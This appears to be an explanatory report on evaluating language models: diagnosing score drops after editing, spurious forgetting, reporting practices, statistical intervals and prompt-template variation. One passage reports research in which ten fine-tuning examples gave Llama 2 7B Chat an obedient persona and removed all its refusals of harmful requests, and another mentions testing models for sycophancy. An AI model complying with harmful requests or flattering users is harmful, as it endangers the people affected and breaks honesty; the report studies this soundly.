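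Stable GLUE scores can also be misleading. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL with several methods and found very small differences on most general tasks, including GLUE. But after editing with one of the methods, LoRA, the models' perplexity on a word prediction task (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose into the millions for GPT-J and the billions for GPT2-XL. A model that chose at random among their roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of only about 50,000. The GLUE scores probably had little room to fall because they were already close to what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

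### How training can hide what a model knows

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether apparent forgetting is real. The researchers trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

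To test whether the model still knew the facts, they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half was about 96%, even at the end of training on the new people. Retraining on one person's birthday can't teach the model another's, so it must have kept most of the facts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how such facts can become hidden. They compared the scores that a model gives to all possible answers before training (time 0) and at a later time t. For an old fact a, they split the change into two parts:

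z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c(t) is the average change over all old facts of the same type, such as hometowns, and v_a(t) is what remains of the change for that one fact after subtracting c(t). The term c(t) extends the threshold-shift model's constant to many possible answers.

In Palit and colleagues' main experiment, a small model learned two groups of facts, A and B, whose answers came from different lists. It then trained only on new facts with answers from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined. When they subtracted c(t) from the scores, only the slow decline remained.

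The shift occurs because the model represents questions of the same type similarly, so a training step that makes B's answers more probable for a new person also makes them more probable for everyone else. When the new answers came from both lists, these effects largely canceled out and there was no sudden collapse. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning a model on data where the answer is usually "yes" could make it more likely to answer "yes" on QQP.

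They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained language model. The model's recall of real facts fell when it was trained on facts about invented people, then recovered as it learned the new facts. When it was trained on real products and their makers, its recall of the old facts fell and never recovered. Removing the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. These experiments tested factual recall, and only one of the models was a pretrained language model, so the results support a possible mechanism for GLUE collapses but don't show how common it is.

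Classification may be especially vulnerable to this kind of forgetting. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that it mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, and a GLUE answer is often only one or two tokens long.

Recovering a capability doesn't always require retraining. Palit and colleagues cite *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, in which a different prompt restored capabilities that a model seemed to have lost.

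### Five readings before and after

An evaluator can distinguish the main causes of a drop by taking five readings from both versions of the model, using the same test items, prompts and code:

1. The number of times the model predicts each label.
2. The invalid-answer rate.
3. The AUC of the zero-shot label scores.
4. The calibrated zero-shot score, with the bias estimated separately for each version.
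5. The few-shot score, averaged over several sets of demonstrations.

The following numbers are invented. A company edits a model and tests it on 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. The zero-shot and few-shot scores come from the model's written answers, while the AUC and calibrated score come from its label probabilities. The last three columns show possible results after the edit, depending on the cause.

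| Reading | Before | Label shift | Format failure | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | 84% | 51% | 25% | 54% |
| Answers "positive" / "negative" | 500 / 500 | 989 / 11 | 150 / 150 | 500 / 500 |
| Invalid-answer rate | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| AUC | 92% | 92% | 92% | 56% |
| Calibrated zero-shot score | 84% | 84% | 84% | 54% |
| Few-shot score | 88% | 87% | 87% | 55% |

In the label-shift case, the edit adds 3 to the log-odds of "positive" for every review, as in the earlier threshold-shift example. The model still classifies all 500 positive reviews correctly, but only 11 of the negative ones.

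In a **format failure**, the model now answers 700 of the 1,000 reviews with phrases such as "a lovely film" instead of a label. It gets 252 of the other 300 right (84%), so it scores 25% overall. The label probabilities still separate the two classes as well as before, and demonstrations bring back the expected format.

**Lost ability.** The average score moves from +1 to +0.1 for positive reviews and from −1 to −0.1 for negative ones, while the spread stays the same. The model still gives readable answers and uses both labels equally, so the first two readings look normal. But the AUC is close to 50%, and neither calibration nor demonstrations help much.

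The label counts alone can't identify a label shift, because a model that has lost the ability and also favors "positive" could produce the same 989 and 11. But that model's AUC would be close to 50%, and calibration wouldn't restore its accuracy. If a commercial service doesn't provide label probabilities, evaluators have to rely mostly on the few-shot score to tell the two cases apart.

A model may also have a low AUC but a high few-shot score, which neither a label shift nor unreadable answers would explain. The model may no longer recognize the task from the instruction, or it may be relearning the task from the demonstrations. A modification can also cause several of these problems at once.

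### Does few-shot recovery prove that the ability survived?

A high few-shot score shows that the modified model can do the task with examples, but not that it kept everything it knew. Llama-2 learned from demonstrations alone to tell two people's private messages apart, so a model might relearn a damaged classification skill the same way. The demonstrations may also provide a shortcut, such as a label pattern that matches the test answers.

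One check is to give both the original and modified models demonstrations with random labels. If only the modified model needs correct labels, it becomes more plausible that it is relearning the task from the demonstrations.

Zheng and colleagues' retraining test is stronger evidence because it used facts that the model couldn't infer from the retraining data. The same design wouldn't work as well on SST-2, because a model retrained on half of the reviews could learn to recognize praise in the other half even if it had lost that ability.

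Zheng and colleagues also tested safety training, where recovery is harder to interpret. Llama 2 7B Chat resisted every harmful request in a benchmark, but after fine-tuning on just ten examples that gave it an obedient persona, it resisted none. After fine-tuning on ten refusals, it resisted about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, or the ten refusals may have taught the model to refuse every request, which would score 100% on this benchmark.

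This case also shows why a loss matters even when it can be reversed. Before the repair, the model complied with harmful requests, regardless of what remained in its weights. Most people type a question without including solved examples, so a model that now needs examples to answer properly has become worse for them. A company that sorts reviews with a zero-shot prompt would have to change its prompt or its parser after the update.

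If the few-shot score doesn't recover, that is evidence of damage but not proof that the ability is gone, because some models fail to learn even the answer format from a few examples.

### Training every model briefly before the test

Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, found a clear example in OLMo-1B, a small base model. They fine-tuned it on 32,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets, half about science and half about everyday situations, to teach it to answer with a letter. They then tested it on new benchmarks:

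| Benchmark | Guessing | Letter, zero-shot | Letter, three demonstrations | Answer text, zero-shot | Letter, after format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.4% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| PIQA | 50.0% | 51.6% | 46.9% | 73.4% | 62.4% |

Demonstrations didn't help OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, but format training raised its accuracy by 33 points. Its answer-text score of 46.1% shows that it could already identify many of the correct answers. PIQA, which has two options per question, was the only benchmark where scoring the answer text worked better than format training.

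The training may have taught more than the format. Using only the science questions raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, another science test, to 58.3%, compared with 35.3% when using only the everyday questions. Subject knowledge may explain part of this difference, but the model trained on everyday questions also hadn't fully learned the format. It scored 67% on a simple artificial test of the letter format with four options, while the model trained on science questions scored 100%.

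An evaluator could train the original and modified models on the answer format, using the same data for both. If their scores then match, the modification probably changed mainly how the model answers. The training data should come from a different subject than the test, so that it doesn't restore the knowledge the test measures.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, went further and trained each model on the benchmark's own task. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, including seven GLUE tasks, using up to 50,000 training examples. They chose the best checkpoint on a validation set and tested it zero-shot.

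This made the model rankings much more consistent across benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ between pairs of benchmarks, which measures how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it increased for 274 of the 276 pairs. Zhang and colleagues think that ordinary tests partly measure how much each model has already been trained on similar tasks, and that equal training removes much of this advantage. They excluded six benchmarks that had problems during fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of the models failing to improve, so the method may work less well on some tasks.

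They describe the result as a model's potential after adaptation, and recommend ordinary testing for measuring performance in use. Train-before-test is therefore a good way to choose a model for further fine-tuning, but a weak test for damage. Training on thousands of labeled reviews could teach sentiment classification to a model that had lost the skill, and the damaged and original versions might score the same after the same training. Format training on unrelated questions is less likely to hide such a loss.

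## How to report and read zero-shot and few-shot results

A zero-shot accuracy of 52% on SST-2 can come from label bias, unreadable answers or a real inability to judge sentiment. Readers can often tell these apart, but only if the evaluator reports more than the accuracy. Seven items cover most of what they need:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts, including spacing and any chat template | Even removing a colon can change the label bias. |
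| The number, text and order of the demonstrations, and how the evaluator chose them | Their labels can bias the answers, and examples chosen for their similarity to the test item can give the answer away. |
| The scoring rule, including how it treats unreadable answers | On the same SST-2 prompts, the base Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 4.1% with generation scoring and 69.2% with likelihood scoring. |
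| The versions of the model and the evaluation software | Three programs gave LLaMA-65B MMLU scores between 48.8% and 63.7%. |
| The constant-answer baseline for the items scored | An accuracy of 68% on MRPC looks like a skill until the reader knows that always answering "yes" scores 68.4%. |
| How often the model predicted each label | A score near the baseline can come from a constant answer or from guessing, and the counts show which. |
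| The invalid-answer rate | Without it, readers can't tell wrong answers from unreadable ones. |

If a second model judges the answers, the report should also include the prompt given to that model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 different prompts for judging four chat models of similar ability. The ranking of the four changed with 36% of the prompts.

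### A weak results table and a better one

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model and reports its SST-2 accuracy before and after. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 52.0 | 89.0 |

The zero-shot score falls almost to the constant-answer baseline, so a reader might conclude that the fine-tuned model always gives the same answer. A better table would rule that out:

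| Model and prompt | Mean accuracy, with 95% interval | Worst to best template | Answers: positive / negative / invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 50.9% | – | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| Before, zero-shot | 82.0% ± 2.4 | 74% to 87% | 55% / 43% / 2% |
| After, zero-shot | 52.0% ± 2.2 | 31% to 79% | 30% / 28% / 42% |
| Before, few-shot | 90.0% ± 1.9 | 85% to 93% | 51% / 49% / 0% |
| After, few-shot | 89.0% ± 2.0 | 84% to 92% | 52% / 47% / 1% |

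A note under the table would list the remaining details: 872 development reviews, ten templates, and five random sets of four demonstrations, two per label, from the training set. It would also include the scoring method (generation scoring with a 20-token limit, counting unreadable answers as wrong) and links to the prompts, outputs and code version.

The fine-tuned model now gives an unreadable answer 42% of the time zero-shot. Its readable answers are right 90% of the time (52/58), so the main problem is answer format. That 90% could be somewhat too high, since the model may give readable answers mostly on easy reviews.

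### How much a score can vary by chance

If the test items are a random sample of similar items, an accuracy p on n items has a 95% interval of about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

On RTE's 277 development items, a score near 50% has an interval of about 6 points either way. The table shows the margin for other tasks:

| Task | Items | Margin near 50% | Margin near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | ±13.1 points | ±7.9 points |
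| RTE | 277 | ±5.9 | ±3.5 |
| SST-2 | 872 | ±3.3 | ±2.0 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,815 | ±1.0 | ±0.6 |
| QQP | 40,430 | ±0.5 | ±0.3 |

The formula is only rough for a set as small as CB, especially when the score is close to 0% or 100%.

A model that gets 158 RTE items right scores 57.0%, with an interval from 51.2% to 62.9%. This interval includes the constant-answer baseline of 52.7%, so the score is weak evidence that the model can do the task at all.

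### Comparing two models on the same items

Comparing two separate intervals wastes information if both models answered the same items. Items that are easy for both models or hard for both don't help determine which model is better, so a paired comparison uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Let b be the number of items that only model A got right, and c the number that only model B got right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

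√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose A gets 180 of the 277 RTE items right (65.0%) and B gets 166 right (59.9%). Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 5.1 points with a margin of 8.1, which is inconclusive. The paired result depends on how often the models disagree:

| Only A right | Only B right | Difference | 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5.1 points | ±3.6 | 0.009 |
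| 64 | 50 | 5.1 points | ±7.5 | about 0.22 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test and give the probability that a fair coin would split the disagreements at least this unevenly. In the first row, A is very likely better on items of this kind. The second row has the same accuracies, but its results don't show whether A is better.

The method works equally well for comparing one model before and after a modification, or two prompts. It requires the result for each item, so others can't apply it if a report publishes only averages.

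### Why template variation needs its own figure

The interval above covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of test items, but not the variation between templates. Voronov and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 17 points across templates for Llama 2 13B on SST-2, where its average accuracy was 79%. With 872 reviews, the sampling standard error at that accuracy is 1.4 points.

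If an evaluator averages the scores from T randomly chosen templates, with a standard deviation σ between templates and a sampling standard error s, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(σ²/T + s²)

With σ = 17 and s = 1.4, this is 17.1 points for one template, 5.6 for ten and 2.2 for 100. Adding reviews reduces only s, so the one-template figure would still be 17 points with a million reviews. If a report combines the two sources into a single margin, readers can't tell whether the evaluator needs more items or more templates.

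The choice of demonstrations is a third source of variation. An evaluator can measure it by running each template with several random sets of demonstrations, and can report the standard deviation between sets separately.

*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) shows how much the draw of examples can matter, although in fine-tuning rather than prompting. Dubey trained BERT and GPT-2 classifiers on 50 or 100 labeled examples, redrawing the training and test sets 20 to 100 times per task. Differences between methods varied considerably from draw to draw, even though the comparisons were paired. Dubey recommends that few-shot benchmarks supply several training sets instead of one.

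### Summarizing the scores from many templates

No single summary of the scores is best for every purpose:

| Summary | Question it answers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median | How well does the model do with a typical prompt? | It can hide templates that fail badly. |
| Worst case, or 5% quantile | How badly could it do for someone who words the prompt unluckily? | The worst score tends to fall as the evaluator adds templates. |
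| Best case, or 95% quantile | How well could it do with a carefully chosen prompt? | Some of the best score is luck. |
| Spread or standard deviation | How much does the wording matter? | A model that always gives the same answer has a spread of zero. |

The 5% quantile is the score that about 5% of templates fall below. Quantiles are safer to report than the lowest and highest scores because they depend less on how many templates the evaluator tried.

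Chance alone can produce a large spread in scores across templates on a small test set. If a model guesses at random on RTE with ten templates, the best and worst scores will differ by about 9 points on average. The best score will average about 54.6%, which is above the constant-answer baseline.

Running every template on every item is expensive. For MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, 100 templates would require 1.4 million answers. PromptEval, the method from Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the distribution from a small fraction of them:

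1. Choose a small sample of template-question pairs, balanced so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
2. Run the model on those pairs and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit a model in which every template i has a quality θᵢ and every question j has a difficulty βⱼ, with P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).
4. Use the fitted model to predict the missing results, then average the observed and predicted results for each template.
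5. Read the median and other quantiles from the 100 estimated scores.

For example, a template with quality 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question of difficulty 0, but only 27% on one of difficulty 2. Results on one template therefore help estimate how hard the questions are for the others. The method can also use features of the templates, such as their punctuation or an embedding of their text, so that results on one template count towards the estimates for similar ones.

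On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles across 100 templates using about as many model answers as it takes to run two templates in full. Estimating the extreme quantiles took more answers than estimating the median, so worst-case and best-case estimates are less reliable when there are few answers.

The formula treats a good template as better on every question, which is a limitation for tasks with fixed labels. A template that pushes the model toward "yes" helps on the "yes" items and hurts on the "no" items. An evaluator could reduce this problem by sampling both classes equally for each template.

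Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models. Each model's average score over the 57 subjects changed fairly little between templates, and Llama 3 70B Instruct ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, scores with the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points. Subjects average only about 250 questions, so part of that difference is probably noise.

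### Choosing prompts with labels that nobody counts

A prompt may score well because of labeled data that the few-shot count leaves out. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much such data helps. They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they gave the models five examples and had about 12 candidate prompts.

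They then chose a prompt using only the five examples. One method was cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four. Prompts chosen this way scored on average 5 to 7 points lower than the prompt that did best on held-out data, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

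Some of the gap may be luck, because Perez and colleagues appear to have chosen and scored the best prompt on the same test questions. But they found a similar pattern on RTE, CB and WiC with only three or four candidate prompts. On CB, the largest GPT-3 model had a 20% chance of scoring 15 points lower than it would with an average prompt.

The extra labels can also change which method looks best. ADAPET, a few-shot fine-tuning method, averaged 77.2 on SuperGLUE with training settings chosen using validation data. With settings chosen using the 32 training examples, it averaged 73.0, below the 74.1 of an earlier method, PET.

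Zero-shot results can also depend on labeled data. Perez and colleagues point out that CLIP's developers tuned the image classifier's prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images before reporting its zero-shot ImageNet score. The developers attributed a 5% gain to prompt tuning alone.

Perez and colleagues recommend listing every prompt considered, explaining how the final one was chosen, and counting the examples used for that choice as part of the few-shot data. If someone tries 20 prompts on 500 labeled reviews and then runs the best one with four demonstrations, the result uses 504 labeled examples.

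Tuning prompts on labeled data is reasonable if the evaluator discloses it and tests the chosen prompt on different items. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of a benchmark for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. That split would suit RTE badly, because a quarter of its development set is only 69 items, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points when accuracy is near 50%. It makes more sense to tune on RTE's training set and save the whole development set for the final test.

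### Which number fits which claim

An evaluator who wants to claim that a model works well in ordinary use should score its written answers to prompts like those its users write. For most chatbots, that means zero-shot prompts without label calibration. An answer that the scoring script can't parse should count as wrong if the user's software couldn't parse it either. The mean score across prompts is the natural main result, and the 5% quantile shows how well the model does for users who happen to word their prompts badly.

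Users also care whether the model is right every time, which accuracy on a single try doesn't measure. If a model has an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. A model that always fails on the same 3% of questions and gets the rest right would also average 97%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the difference between these models matters because developers can target a fixed set of failures more easily than unpredictable ones. It recommends running every task several times and reporting the variation for each task.

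Consistency across prompts also needs careful scoring. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer to a question. This share averaged 0.849 on questions with a correct answer and 0.787 on questions about opinions and values. Paraphrasing had little effect (0.913 across all questions), but reordering the options lowered the share to 0.407.

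The figure for option order may be misleading. The paper explains how it converted replaced labels such as "1" back to "A", but doesn't clearly describe doing the same for shuffled options. If the researchers compared letters, a model that always chose the same answer text would look inconsistent. Kamal and colleagues recommend reporting each type of prompt change separately, which at least keeps one doubtful category from distorting the rest.

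Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt are an important control. In a five-day project in July 2026, a small team tested how rewording prompts affects alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. They evaluated 14 models for honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using 26 variations of each prompt. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

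For almost all the models, rewording a prompt changed the sycophancy score more than repeating the original did. The pattern was less clear on the other two tests, and more capable models weren't reliably more stable. Presenting a situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, but this framing arguably changes the question as well as its wording.

The study had only seven original prompts, and many scores were close to the minimum or maximum. Language models wrote the variations and judged the answers. With so many combinations of prompt change and test, some effects would look significant by chance. The results support varying the prompts in alignment evaluations, but they don't show how large the effect usually is.

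A claim about the most a model can do requires a different test. The evaluator should try several prompts and demonstration sets, choose the best combination on separate data, and report its score on new items along with the amount of tuning. Calibrated scores and label probabilities can also help. The result is still only a lower bound, because another prompt might do better.

To compare two training methods, an evaluator should test the resulting models on the same items, templates and demonstration sets, and report paired differences. Using several prompts makes the comparison fairer, because a single prompt could happen to suit one model better. The evaluator should also train more than one model with each method, using different random seeds, because a difference between two individual models may not recur when the methods are used again.

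Comparing what models can do by giving them all the same prompt can be unfair. The International Network recommends always scoring models by the same criteria, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to get each model's best performance.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, on January 30, 2026. Its voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period ended on March 31.

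According to the comment from Princeton University, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items. It also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out variation caused by the prompt format, as happens when evaluators report only a sampling interval.

In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST analyzed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that can separate sources of variation and estimate each item's difficulty. PromptEval's formula is based on a similar idea.

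The International Network's guidance, completed in July 2026, is more specific about records. It calls for full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider, exact code version, prompt templates and scoring settings. It also calls for standard errors or intervals, and for someone to read transcripts for formatting errors and refusals, which would catch many unreadable answers. But it doesn't list the constant-answer baseline or the predicted-label counts, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still report 51% accuracy for a model that gave the same answer to every question.

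Published results fall well short of this guidance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature, which controls randomness in the output, was missing from 93.9%, and the limit on output length was missing from 95.6%.

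Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. When more than one organization reported results for the same model and metric, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

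The 96.5% figure probably overstates the problem in one way, because temperature and output limits don't affect likelihood scoring. Some developers may also have published settings that never reached the database. But for ordinary benchmarks the basic check requires only temperature and output limits, so a result could pass without reporting the prompt, the demonstrations or the invalid-answer rate.
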